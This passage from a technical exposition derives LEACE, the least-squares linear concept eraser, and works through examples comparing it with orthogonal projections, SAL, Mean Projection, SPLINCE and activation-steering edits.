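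The general solution works the same way. It replaces each coordinate with its best approximation from the quantities that are uncorrelated with the label.

### The constant keeps the mean in place

Let $\mu = \mathbb{E}[X]$, and let $c = P\mu + b - \mu$ be the distance by which the edit moves the mean. The change to a vector is then $(P - I)(X - \mu) + c$, and its expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX + b - X\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (P-I)(X-\mu)\rVert^2 + \lVert c\rVert^2.$$

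The cross term vanishes because $X - \mu$ averages to zero. Since $b$ doesn't appear in the constraint, it is free to make $c$ zero, whatever $P$ is. This gives $b^* = \mu - P\mu$, and the edit becomes

$$r(x) = \mu + P(x - \mu).$$

The edit leaves the overall mean unchanged and moves every class mean onto it. We still have to choose $P$, and for this we can assume without loss of generality that $X$ and $Z$ have mean zero.

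### Solving row by row in whitened coordinates

Write $P_i$ for the $i$-th row of $P$. The squared change is a sum over coordinates,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX - X\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^d \mathbb{E}\,(P_i X - X_i)^2,$$

and the constraint says $P_i\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ for each $i$. No term and no constraint involves two rows, so the problem splits into $d$ separate ones. Each asks for the weighted sum $P_iX$ that comes closest to $X_i$ while having zero covariance with the label.

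The coordinates of $X$ are usually correlated with one another, which makes this awkward. If a coordinate has to go, the best weights on all the others change. Whitening gets rid of the difficulty. Let $Y = WX$, with $W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^+$ as before, and suppose that the data vary in $m$ directions. Whitened data have the same variance in all of these directions, so the axes can be rotated without introducing any correlations. Choose axes such that:

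- $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$ carry all the variation, each with variance 1 and uncorrelated with the rest;
- the first $\ell$ axes span the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which is the cross-covariance of $Y$ and $Z$.

With this choice, $Y_1, \dots, Y_\ell$ covary with the label, and $Y_{\ell+1}, \dots, Y_m$ do not.

Whitening loses nothing, because $X = W^+Y$ recovers the original vector. So $X_i = \sum_j w_{ij}Y_j$ for some fixed weights $w_{ij}$. Any candidate for its replacement is also a weighted sum of the same quantities, $P_iX = \sum_j a_{ij}Y_j$. Since the $Y_j$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the error has no cross terms:

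$$\mathbb{E}\,(P_iX - X_i)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^m (a_{ij} - w_{ij})^2.$$

The candidate's covariance with the label is $\sum_{j \le \ell} a_{ij}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_j, Z)$. These $\ell$ covariance vectors are linearly independent, so the sum is zero only if $a_{ij} = 0$ for every $j \le \ell$. The constraint does not restrict the other weights, and the error is smallest when $a_{ij} = w_{ij}$ for $j > \ell$. The solution therefore drops the whitened coordinates that covary with the label and keeps the original weights on the others.

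To write this as a matrix formula, let $\Pi$ be the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which is $\Pi = (W\Sigma_{XZ})(W\Sigma_{XZ})^+$. Then $\Pi WX$ contains just the whitened coordinates that have to go, and $W^+$ converts them back to the original units. Subtracting the result gives

$$P^* = I - W^+\,\Pi\,W, \qquad r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - W^+\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mu).$$

$P^*$ satisfies the constraint $P^*\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. $\Pi$ leaves the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$ unchanged, so $P^*\Sigma_{XZ} = \Sigma_{XZ} - W^+W\Sigma_{XZ}$. The matrix $W^+W$ projects onto the directions in which the data vary. Directions in which the data do not vary have zero covariance with the label, so this projection leaves $\Sigma_{XZ}$ unchanged and the difference is zero. The minimum is the sum of the squared weights on the dropped coordinates, which equals $\operatorname{tr}(\Pi\Sigma_{XX})$,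 where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

In the four-point example, the matrices are

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{bmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 2\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W\Sigma_{XZ} = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{bmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Whitening turns the parallelogram of points into a square with corners at $\pm(1,3)/\sqrt5$ and $\pm(3,-1)/\sqrt5$. Along the direction $(-1,2)/\sqrt5$, the two corners with $Z=1$ have coordinate 1 and the other two have coordinate −1. Removing this coordinate and undoing the whitening gives back the matrix with rows $(1,0)$ and $(1,0)$.

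The edit does not depend on which square root of the covariance is used. Tello Ayala and colleagues derive the same edit for an invertible covariance using its Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix $L$ with $\Sigma_{XX} = LL^\top$. With this substitution, the objective becomes the sum of squared differences between the entries of two matrices. The constraint confines each column of one matrix to a subspace, so the solution is again an orthogonal projection. Whitening with $L^{-1}$ differs from whitening with $W$ only by a rotation, which cancels when the formula converts back to the original coordinates.

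### A second proof, with random variables as vectors

*LEACE* also proves the result geometrically. Treat each weighted sum $u^\top X$ as a single vector in an abstract space, and use covariance as the inner product:

$$\langle u^\top X,\, v^\top X\rangle = \operatorname{Cov}(u^\top X,\, v^\top X) = u^\top\Sigma_{XX}\,v.$$

In this space, a quantity's squared length is its variance, and two quantities are perpendicular when they are uncorrelated. The quantities uncorrelated with the label form a subspace, because any weighted sum of them is also uncorrelated with it. The expected squared error $\mathbb{E}(P_iX - X_i)^2$ is the squared distance between $P_iX$ and $X_i$, so the best replacement for $X_i$ is the nearest point in this subspace, which is its orthogonal projection. Whitening is needed only to compute the projection, since it turns the covariance inner product into the ordinary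 dot product.

The geometry also leads to a version of the formula without square roots. The directions perpendicular to the subspace are the coordinates of $\hat Z = \Sigma_{ZX}\Sigma_{XX}^+X$, the least-squares prediction of the label from the representation. ($\Sigma_{ZX}$ is the transpose of $\Sigma_{XZ}$.) LEACE therefore subtracts from $X$ whatever a linear regression of $X$ on $\hat Z$ explains:

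$$P^* = I - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\big(\Sigma_{ZX}\,\Sigma_{XX}^+\,\Sigma_{XZ}\big)^+\,\Sigma_{ZX}\,\Sigma_{XX}^+.$$

Expanding $\Pi$ in the earlier formula gives the same expression. The regression uses the predicted label $\hat Z$, which is a function of $X$, so LEACE can edit an example whose true label is unknown.

### Why the same matrix is optimal for every norm

The mean squared change weights all directions equally. One could instead measure a change $v$ by $\lVert v\rVert_M^2 = v^\top M v$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that can give directions different weights, none of them negative. Choosing $M = I$ gives the ordinary Euclidean distance, and $M = \Sigma_{XX}^+$ gives the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each change relative to the spread of the data in that direction.

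The optimal edit doesn't depend on $M$. For any fixed direction $v$, the argument for a single coordinate $X_i$ also applies to $v^\top X$, so the best approximation that is uncorrelated with the label is $v^\top P^*X$. $P^*$ therefore minimises the expected squared error in every direction. The squared error measured with $\lVert\cdot\rVert_M$ is a weighted sum of squared errors along $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors of $M$, and $P^*$ minimises each term. Improving the edit in one direction doesn't make it worse in another, because the constraint applies to each row of $P$ separately.

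This partly addresses the worry that a network may depend heavily on a direction in which its vectors hardly vary, because multiplying that direction's weight by a thousand would lead to the same edit. *LEACE* suggests treating $M$ as a local approximation to a measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much a probability distribution has changed. But the theorem requires one $M$ for all inputs. If the network is sensitive to different directions on different inputs, LEACE may not be the edit that disturbs its output least.

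When $\Sigma_{XX}$ is invertible and $M$ gives every direction a positive weight, $P^*$ is the only minimiser. There are two exceptions:

- If the data don't vary in some direction, $P$ can do anything to that direction at no cost, since no centred vector has a component there. LEACE leaves such directions unchanged, which is why its formula starts from $I$ and not from $W^+W$.
- If $M$ gives some direction zero weight, errors in that direction are free, and any edit that satisfies the constraint there is equally good.

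In the first case, the competing matrices produce identical edited vectors on the data distribution. They differ only on inputs outside the subspace that contains the data.

### The formula for two classes

With two classes, a single 0/1 label is enough, and $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is one column, $g$. If $\Sigma_{XX}$, now written $\Sigma$, is invertible, the regression formula simplifies to

$$P^* = I - \frac{g\,(\Sigma^{-1}g)^\top}{g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g}.$$

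The length of $g$ cancels, and $g = p(1-p)\,\delta$, where $p$ is the share of one class and $\delta$ is the difference between the class means, so one can replace $g$ with $\delta$. One-hot coding doesn't change the result, because the two columns it gives are negatives of each other. If $\Sigma$ isn't invertible, its pseudoinverse replaces $\Sigma^{-1}$. Aimoldin and colleagues note that even then the null space is the line through $\delta$, the same as for Mean Projection and for SAL with one direction removed.

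Applied to a vector, the formula is

$$r(x) = x - \frac{(\Sigma^{-1}\delta)^\top(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

The edit moves every vector parallel to $\delta$, the line that joins the class means. The distance depends on the vector's component along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which is generally a different direction from $\delta$.

That second direction comes from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating groups. As *Covariance Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2025) describes it, the method looks for the direction with the most variance between classes relative to the variance within them. For two classes the answer is $S^{-1}\delta$, where $S$ is the average covariance within the classes. LEACE uses the total covariance instead, but the direction is the same. The total covariance is $\Sigma = S + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$, so, when $S$ is invertible,

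$$\Sigma\,S^{-1}\delta = \big(1 + p(1-p)\,\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta\big)\,\delta,$$

and multiplying both sides by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shows that $S^{-1}\delta$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

In the four-point example, $\delta = (0,2)$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta = (-2, 2)$. The component that determines the edit is therefore proportional to $x_2 - x_1$, which equals the label. When $X_2$ is 0, it does not determine the label on its own, although *LEACE* remarks that all of the information about $Z$ is in $X_2$. $X_1$ has zero covariance with the label but still helps to predict it, because subtracting $X_1$ from $X_2$ leaves $Z$. The edit uses both coordinates to compute how far to move each point, then changes only the second.

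The two directions coincide when $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, for instance when the data have the same variance in every direction. $P^*$ is then the orthogonal projection that Mean Projection uses. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a paper on changing a model's behaviour by editing its internal vectors, identifies a regime in which the two directions are strongly correlated.

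A study of brain recordings from different devices arrives at the two-class edit by a shorter route. Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations*, whiten with the within-class covariance and let $v$ be the whitened difference of means. Any valid matrix $F$ in these coordinates has to satisfy $Fv = 0$, and the expected squared change is

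$$\lVert F - I\rVert_F^2 + p(1-p)\lVert v\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The second term doesn't depend on $F$, so the best choice is the matrix closest to the identity that sends $v$ to zero, $I - vv^\top/\lVert v\rVert^2$. Undoing the whitening gives the LEACE matrix. They also assume that the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. In that case $S^{-1}\delta$ gives the log-likelihood ratio, up to a constant, and the edit makes the two distributions identical, so that nonlinear classifiers fail too.

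The same paper considers subtracting only a fraction $\alpha$ of the correction. The matrix then has determinant $1 - \alpha$, so it is invertible unless $\alpha = 1$. Even at $\alpha = 0.99$, a newly trained probe could recover everything, although a fixed classifier trained on the original vectors might give different answers.

### How many dimensions a label costs

The matrix $I - P^* = W^+\Pi W$ has the same rank as $\Sigma_{XZ}$, so erasing a one-hot label with $k$ classes removes at most $k - 1$ dimensions, whatever the size of the representation. It removes fewer if the class means lie in a space of fewer than $k - 1$ dimensions. For example, if three class means lie on one line, erasure removes one dimension.

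This reduction doesn't apply to labels with several numerical components. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) compares LEACE fitted to $K$ clusters, which removes at most $K-1$ dimensions, with LEACE fitted to 32 continuous features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into many separate features. LEACE can remove at most 32 dimensions for these features, and it removed all 32 in each of the paper's six settings. The number of dimensions removed is a poor guide to the size of the change, however, because one direction can hold far more variance than another.

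### Variance kept and variance removed

LEACE splits each centred vector into a part that it keeps, $P^*(X-\mu)$, and a part that it removes, $(I - P^*)(X-\mu)$. Where the data vary, the kept part is a combination of $Y_{\ell+1}, \dots, Y_m$ and the removed part is a combination of $Y_1, \dots, Y_\ell$. These whitened coordinates are uncorrelated, so the two parts are uncorrelated as well, and their covariance matrices add up to the original one:

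$$\Sigma_{XX} = P^*\Sigma_{XX}P^{*\top} + (I-P^*)\,\Sigma_{XX}\,(I-P^*)^\top.$$

The trace of a covariance matrix is the total variance, the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Taking the trace of each term gives

$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{XX}) = \operatorname{tr}\big(P^*\Sigma_{XX}P^{*\top}\big) + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r_{\text{LEACE}}(X) - X\rVert^2.$$

The total variance therefore equals the variance kept plus the mean squared change. In the four-point example, the total is 3. LEACE keeps 2 and removes 1. The identity also holds for the orthogonal projection, which keeps 1 and removes 2.

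For an orthogonal projection, this is Pythagoras' theorem, and it holds for each centred vector separately. For LEACE, it generally holds only on average. For example, the edit reduces the squared length of $(1,2)$ from 5 to 2, but it moves $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, increasing the squared length from 1 to 2.

The matrix form of the identity is stronger, since it means that LEACE never increases the variance of the data in any direction. Yet *LEACE* includes a safeguard against increased total variance. When Belrose and colleagues first erased a concept at every layer of a language model, the vectors at some layers grew without limit, which they attributed to the fact that an oblique projection can lengthen individual vectors. They therefore computed $\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma_{XX}P^\top)$ and, if it exceeded $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{XX})$, mixed $P$ with the orthogonal projection from SAL until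 the two traces were equal. The mixture still erases the concept, because the valid matrices form a subspace. But if $P$ is the exact LEACE matrix for $\Sigma_{XX}$, the first trace cannot exceed the second, so the safeguard can take effect only if rounding errors or an adjusted covariance estimate have made $P$ deviate from the formula. This bound may fail on inputs whose covariance differs from $\Sigma_{XX}$. If most of them resembled $(1,0)$, the edit would lengthen them on average.

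## Why the best projection is oblique, and when a small change matters

LEACE's matrix $P^*$ satisfies $(P^*)^2 = P^*$, so it is a projection, but generally an oblique one. Earlier linear methods used orthogonal projections. *LEACE* attributes this choice to the well-known fact that the orthogonal projection of a point onto a subspace is the nearest point in that subspace. This fact is only relevant if we already know which subspace the points should land in.

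### What erasure leaves free

Erasure requires the null space of $P$ to contain the columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$. The range of $P$, the subspace where the projected points land, can be any subspace that shares only the zero vector with the null space and together with it spans the whole space. An orthogonal projection requires the range to be perpendicular to the null space, even though a different range could make the edit smaller.

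Projecting orthogonally onto the range that LEACE finds would move every point the shortest possible distance to that range, but it can leave the concept in place because the projection then has a different null space. In the four-point example where $X_2 = X_1 + Z$, LEACE puts all the points on the line $x_2 = x_1$. Orthogonal projection onto that line sends $(1,2)$ to $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(1,0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The mean squared change falls from 1 to 0.5, but the class means end up at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5, -0.5)$, so the concept is still there.

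For two classes, we can write down every projection that erases the concept and removes just one dimension. Let $g$ be the single column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, and let $u$ be any vector with $u^\top g \neq 0$. Then

$$P_u = I - \frac{g\,u^\top}{u^\top g}.$$

All of these matrices move points parallel to $g$. They differ in $u$, which determines how far each point moves. The length of $u$ cancels, so only its direction matters. For BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, that leaves 767 free parameters. The orthogonal projection sets $u = g$. LEACE sets $u = \Sigma^{-1}g$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the representation, assumed here to be invertible.

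### SAL and Mean Projection also erase exactly

The older orthogonal methods may make larger edits than necessary, but some of them do guarantee linear guardedness. SAL projects out the top $n$ left singular vectors of $\Sigma_{XZ}$. If $n$ equals the rank of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, these vectors span all of its columns, so the projection sends every column to zero and the result is linearly guarded. *LEACE* calls this version full-rank SAL.

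When the label has two classes, Mean Projection makes the two class means equal, so it also guards the label. Full-rank SAL is then the same matrix as Mean Projection, because $g$ is a multiple of the difference between those means.

The result seems to conflict with a finding by Shao and colleagues on GloVe. A linear classifier still detected gender perfectly after SAL had removed one direction, and failed only after it had removed two. One direction should be enough, because a two-class label gives a cross-covariance of rank one. A lack of centring may explain the discrepancy. Multiplying the vectors by one-hot labels and averaging, without first subtracting the means, gives a matrix whose two columns are multiples of the class means rather than of their difference. That matrix generally has rank two, and its leading direction may reflect the average word vector more than gender. Removing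 both directions also removes the difference between the class means, but it removes one more dimension than necessary.

### The cost for two classes

Under $P_u$, the change to a centred vector is $-g\,u^\top(X-\mu)/(u^\top g)$. The variance of $u^\top X$ is $u^\top\Sigma u$, so the mean squared change is

$$C(u) = \lVert g\rVert^2\,\frac{u^\top\Sigma\,u}{(u^\top g)^2}.$$

Substituting the two choices of $u$ gives

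$$C_{\text{orthogonal}} = \frac{g^\top\Sigma\,g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}, \qquad C_{\text{LEACE}} = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g}.$$

The first formula holds when the orthogonal edit preserves the mean. SAL as published has no constant term, so on data with a nonzero mean it also shifts the mean, which adds $(g^\top\mu)^2/\lVert g\rVert^2$ to the mean squared change.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows which cost is smaller. It states that $(a^\top c)^2 \le \lVert a\rVert^2\,\lVert c\rVert^2$ for any two vectors, with equality only when they are parallel. Taking $a = \Sigma^{1/2}u$ and $c = \Sigma^{-1/2}g$ gives

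$$(u^\top g)^2 \le (u^\top\Sigma\,u)\,(g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g).$$

Dividing by $(u^\top g)^2\, g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g$ and multiplying by $\lVert g\rVert^2$ turns this into $C_{\text{LEACE}} \le C(u)$ for every $u$. The orthogonal projection is the case $u = g$. We have $C(g) = C_{\text{LEACE}}$ only if $\Sigma^{1/2}g$ is parallel to $\Sigma^{-1/2}g$, which means $g$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. In that case the two projection matrices are the same.

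There is a more intuitive way to see the same thing. Write $g$ in the eigenvector basis of $\Sigma$, and let $\omega_i$ be the share of its squared length that falls on the $i$-th eigenvector, along which the data have variance $\lambda_i$. Then

$$C_{\text{orthogonal}} = \sum_i \omega_i\lambda_i, \qquad C_{\text{LEACE}} = \Big(\sum_i \frac{\omega_i}{\lambda_i}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The mean squared change is the arithmetic mean of the variances for the orthogonal projection and their harmonic mean for LEACE, with the same weights. One small variance is enough to keep the harmonic mean low, even when a large one raises the arithmetic mean.

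### An example with unequal variances

Take $\Sigma = \operatorname{diag}(1, 100)$ and $g = (0.5, 0.5)$, which corresponds to two equally common classes, coded 1 and −1, whose means differ by one unit in each coordinate. This difference is noticeable in the first coordinate, where the standard deviation is 1, but barely visible in the second, where the standard deviation is 10.

The two quadratic forms are $g^\top\Sigma g = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25$ and $g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g = 0.25 + 0.0025 = 0.2525$, and $\lVert g\rVert^2 = 0.5$. So

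$$C_{\text{orthogonal}} = \frac{25.25}{0.5} = 50.5, \qquad C_{\text{LEACE}} = \frac{0.5}{0.2525} \approx 1.98.$$

The total variance is 101. The orthogonal projection removes half of it, while LEACE removes about 2%, although both remove one dimension and erase the concept completely.

The matrices show where the difference comes from:

$$P_{\text{orthogonal}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P^* \approx \begin{bmatrix} 0.01 & -0.01 \\ -0.99 & 0.99 \end{bmatrix}.$$

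The orthogonal projection weights the two coordinates equally when computing how far to move a point, so the noisy second coordinate dominates. LEACE gives almost all the weight to the first coordinate, which predicts the label better. The orthogonal projection sends the point $(0, 10)$, one standard deviation up the second axis, to $(-5, 5)$, while LEACE moves it only to about $(-0.1, 9.9)$. LEACE moves the point $(1, 0)$ farther, by a squared distance of 1.96 compared with 0.5 for the orthogonal projection. LEACE therefore changes some points more than the orthogonal projection does, but it changes points with large second coordinates much less, and those are common in these data.

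For these variances, this example has the largest possible ratio of the orthogonal projection's mean squared change to the oblique projection's. The Kantorovich inequality limits that ratio to $(\kappa+1)^2/(4\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance divided by the smallest. Here $\kappa = 100$, so the limit is 25.5, and $50.5/1.98$ reaches it because $g$ is divided equally between the highest-variance and lowest-variance directions. If $g$ pointed along either axis, the ratio would be 1. An oblique projection therefore has a large advantage only if the variances are very unequal and the concept's direction mixes high-variance and low-variance directions.

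### Same null space, same refitted classifier

A new linear classifier trained on the edited vectors, say to predict professions, will make the same predictions after either edit if there is no penalty on its weights. This is true even though the mean squared change is 50.5 for one edit and 1.98 for the other.

Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be two matrices with the same null space. If $P_1x = P_1x'$ for two inputs, then $x - x'$ lies in the null space of $P_1$, and so in that of $P_2$, which gives $P_2x = P_2x'$. Knowing $P_1x$ is therefore enough to work out $P_2x$. Because both maps are linear, there is a matrix $T$ with $P_2 = TP_1$. A linear classifier with weights $A$ on the second set of edited vectors has the scores

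$$b + A\,P_2x = b + (AT)\,P_1x,$$

and a classifier with weights $AT$ on the first set gives the same scores. The argument also runs in the other direction, so the two edits make exactly the same set of score functions available. If one of those functions has the lowest training loss, fitting will find it after either edit. A constant shift makes no difference, since the classifier's intercept absorbs it. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves this result for projections.

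In the example with unequal variances, both projections keep only the quantity $x_1 - x_2$. The orthogonal projection places it along the direction $(0.5, -0.5)$, and LEACE places it along about $(0.01, -0.99)$. An unrestricted classifier can rescale its weights, so it performs equally well with either direction.

The result applies to LEACE, full-rank SAL and Mean Projection because all three have the span of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ as their null space. It does not apply to INLP, which removes many more dimensions and leaves fewer functions available.

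This holds only if a best function exists and is unique. Logistic regression has no best solution when the training classes are perfectly separable, because larger weights always reduce the loss further. With fewer training examples than dimensions, many functions may fit the training data equally well but disagree on new inputs. In these cases, the result depends on the optimisation procedure, and most procedures are sensitive to the lengths of the vectors. Both cases are realistic possibilities with a modest dataset and 768 or more dimensions.

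### Regularised and frozen layers

The two edits are no longer equivalent when the classifier is regularised, because regularisation penalises large weights, typically in proportion to their squared length. To give the score $x_1 - x_2$ in the example, a classifier needs weights with a squared length of at least 2 after the orthogonal projection, but only 1.02 after LEACE. The penalty for the same score is therefore about twice as large after the orthogonal projection, so the classifier may make different predictions after the two edits.

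The difference is larger if the downstream layer is frozen, meaning it isn't retrained after the edit. Suppose the layer's score is the second coordinate, $x_2$, which has variance 100 in the original data. The orthogonal projection changes this score by 25.25 in mean square, and LEACE by 0.99. As the derivation of $P^*$ showed, LEACE minimises the expected squared error in every direction at once, so it changes the scores of any frozen linear layer as little as an affine eraser can.

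Amnesic probing keeps the network frozen, because it tests how the existing network's behaviour changes when a concept is erased. The later layers are not linear, so the guarantee about linear scores doesn't extend to the network's output. The evidence so far still favours the smaller edit. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of seven language models, loss rose more with SAL than with LEACE in all seven.

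If the frozen layer was fitted by least-squares regression, refitting it after LEACE would not improve it. The layer's original output $\hat Y$ is the least-squares prediction of a task label $Y$ from the original representation $X$. If we again treat random variables as vectors, with covariance as the inner product, $\hat Y$ is the projection of $Y$ onto the linear functions of $X$. After LEACE, the layer's score is the projection of $\hat Y$ onto the smaller subspace of those functions that are uncorrelated with the concept. Projecting onto a subspace and then onto a smaller one inside it gives the same result as projecting onto the smaller one directly, so the score is already the best least-squares prediction of $Y$ from the edited vectors. Full-rank SAL does not have this property in general.

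Small changes therefore do little harm to a task as measured by squared error. But squared error is only one measure of performance, and LEACE's objective treats all directions of change alike. If the concept and the task overlap, LEACE removes the overlap regardless of how that affects the task.

### Protecting a task label: SPLINCE

Gender and profession are correlated in most biography datasets because some occupations have many more women than men. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) argued that existing concept-removal methods also delete some of the features a model should use. They proposed estimating the concept and task directions jointly.

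Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters then built protection for the task into the LEACE problem itself. Their method, SPLINCE (simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation), appeared at NeurIPS 2025 in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It solves

$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX - X\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0,\quad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY},$$

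for centred data. The second constraint keeps the covariance with the task label $Y$ unchanged.

The solution is simplest after whitening. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the span of the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which is related to the concept, and $\mathcal{B}$ the span of the columns of $W\Sigma_{XY}$, which is related to the task. The constraints require the edit to send $\mathcal{A}$ to zero and leave $\mathcal{B}$ unchanged. They don't restrict the directions perpendicular to both, so leaving those directions unchanged gives the smallest least-squares change. This determines the edit on all the data: in whitened coordinates, SPLINCE is the projection whose null space is $\mathcal{A}$ and whose range consists of $\mathcal{B}$ plus everything perpendicular to both $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$. Undoing the whitening gives $P$.

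No solution exists if $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ share a direction, because the edit can't both remove it and keep it. That happens, for instance, if the task label is the concept label, or if both labels have two classes and their mean differences point the same way.

LEACE is the projection that removes $\mathcal{A}$ and keeps everything perpendicular to it after whitening. The two methods therefore coincide exactly when $\mathcal{B}$ is perpendicular to $\mathcal{A}$, or

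$$\Sigma_{ZX}\,\Sigma_{XX}^+\,\Sigma_{XY} = 0.$$

This condition means that the best linear predictions of $Z$ and $Y$ from the representation are uncorrelated. The labels themselves may still be correlated in ways that the representation does not capture linearly.

If both labels have two classes, there is a simple formula for the price of the extra constraint. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the best linear prediction of the concept and the best linear prediction of the task. The formula for $C(u)$ still applies, and the constraint forces $u$ to be perpendicular to $\Sigma_{XY}$. Working through the algebra gives

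$$C_{\text{SPLINCE}} = \frac{C_{\text{LEACE}}}{1-\rho^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the mean squared change is a third larger than LEACE's. With $\rho = 0.95$, it is about ten times LEACE's, and it grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. The protection therefore increases the change most when the concept and the task are hardest to tell apart, which is also when people most want the protection.

### What preserving the covariance does for the task

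A small example shows what SPLINCE preserves. Let the representation $(x_1, x_2)$ have mean zero and identity covariance, so whitening changes nothing. Gender and profession each take the values 1 and −1 equally often. The representation has covariance $(0.5, 0)$ with gender and $(0.4, 0.3)$ with profession, so $\rho = 0.8$.

LEACE sets $x_1$ to zero. SPLINCE replaces it with $\tfrac{4}{3}x_2$, which is uncorrelated with gender and has a covariance of 0.4 with profession, the same as $x_1$ had. The last two rows of the table give the expected squared error when a linear function predicts profession. A constant guess has an error of 1.

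| | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | $(x_1, x_2)$ | $(0, x_2)$ | $(\tfrac{4}{3}x_2, x_2)$ |
| Covariance with gender | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Covariance with profession | (0.4, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.3) |
| Mean squared change | 0 | 1 | 2.78 |
| Total variance | 2 | 1 | 2.78 |
| Error after refitting | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Error of the frozen original predictor | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.19 |

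After refitting, LEACE and SPLINCE give equal errors because they have the same null space, so an unregularised linear classifier gets the same information from both. SPLINCE doesn't recover the information lost with $x_1$. It makes up for the missing covariance by adding a second, scaled-up copy of $x_2$.

For the frozen least-squares predictor, SPLINCE does worse here than LEACE, and even worse than a constant guess, because the predictor's scores keep their covariance with profession but are too large. Their size doesn't affect decisions made with a cut-off at zero. The frozen score is a positive multiple of $x_2$ under both edits, so both give the same classifications. With more dimensions, the two edits can lead to different decisions, and which is better depends on the layer. Under a weight penalty, SPLINCE's enlargement helps the task because a score of $x_2$ requires a squared weight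 length of only 0.36 after SPLINCE, compared with 1 after LEACE, so the penalty restrains the useful direction less.

The case for SPLINCE is therefore mainly empirical. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, it outperformed other erasers on Bias in Bios and on Winobias, a set of sentences that test whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype. LEACE's objective doesn't protect the covariance with the task label. If the edit removes that covariance, a frozen output layer, such as the one a language model uses to choose its next word, can't adapt.

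The table also shows that SPLINCE raised the total variance from 2 to 2.78 as a side effect, whereas LEACE can't increase the variance of the data it was fitted on in any direction. Such increases could build up if one applied SPLINCE at many layers in a row. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* discusses both the larger distortion and the use of several layers as limitations.

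### Activation steering as a special case

Orthogonal projections also turn up in work on *activation steering*, which changes what a generative model produces by editing its internal vectors while it runs. The usual steering vector $s$ is the mean representation of examples with a concept minus the mean of examples without it. To suppress the concept, one removes the component along $s$:

$$f(x) = x - \langle x, s\rangle\, s.$$

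Practitioners arrived at this edit by trial and error. Gaintseva and colleagues proved in 2026 that it is identical to LEACE if the representation has mean zero and identity covariance. Identity covariance gives $W = I$, which reduces LEACE's matrix to $I - gg^\top/\lVert g\rVert^2$, and the constant term disappears because the mean is zero. Since $g$ is a multiple of the difference between the class means, $g/\lVert g\rVert$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1.

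The edit erases the concept only if the steering vector $s$ is scaled to length 1, a step that Gaintseva and colleagues treat as optional when they define the vector. The edit multiplies the component along $s$ by $1 - \lVert s\rVert^2$. If $s$ has length 0.5, three quarters of the component remain, and if it has length 2, the component reverses direction and triples in size.

When the steering vector has length 1, the edit is the same as Mean Projection, so it guards the label for any covariance. The assumptions also make the edit optimal, but weaker ones would suffice. By the equality condition for the two mean squared changes, it is enough that $s$ is an eigenvector of the covariance and that the overall mean has no component along $s$. If only the second condition fails, the steering edit differs from LEACE by a constant shift, which raises the mean squared change by $\langle\mu, s\rangle^2$.

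Real activations rarely meet the condition on the covariance. One has to whiten the data fully, because standardising (rescaling each coordinate to unit variance) leaves correlations between coordinates. Steering in whitened coordinates and then undoing the whitening gives LEACE exactly.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested how much this matters, mostly on a related edit that replaces one concept with another. The steering version subtracts twice the component along $s$, which reflects each vector instead of removing that component. Their LEACE version subtracts twice the LEACE correction, which is the smallest affine edit that reverses the sign of the covariance with the label.

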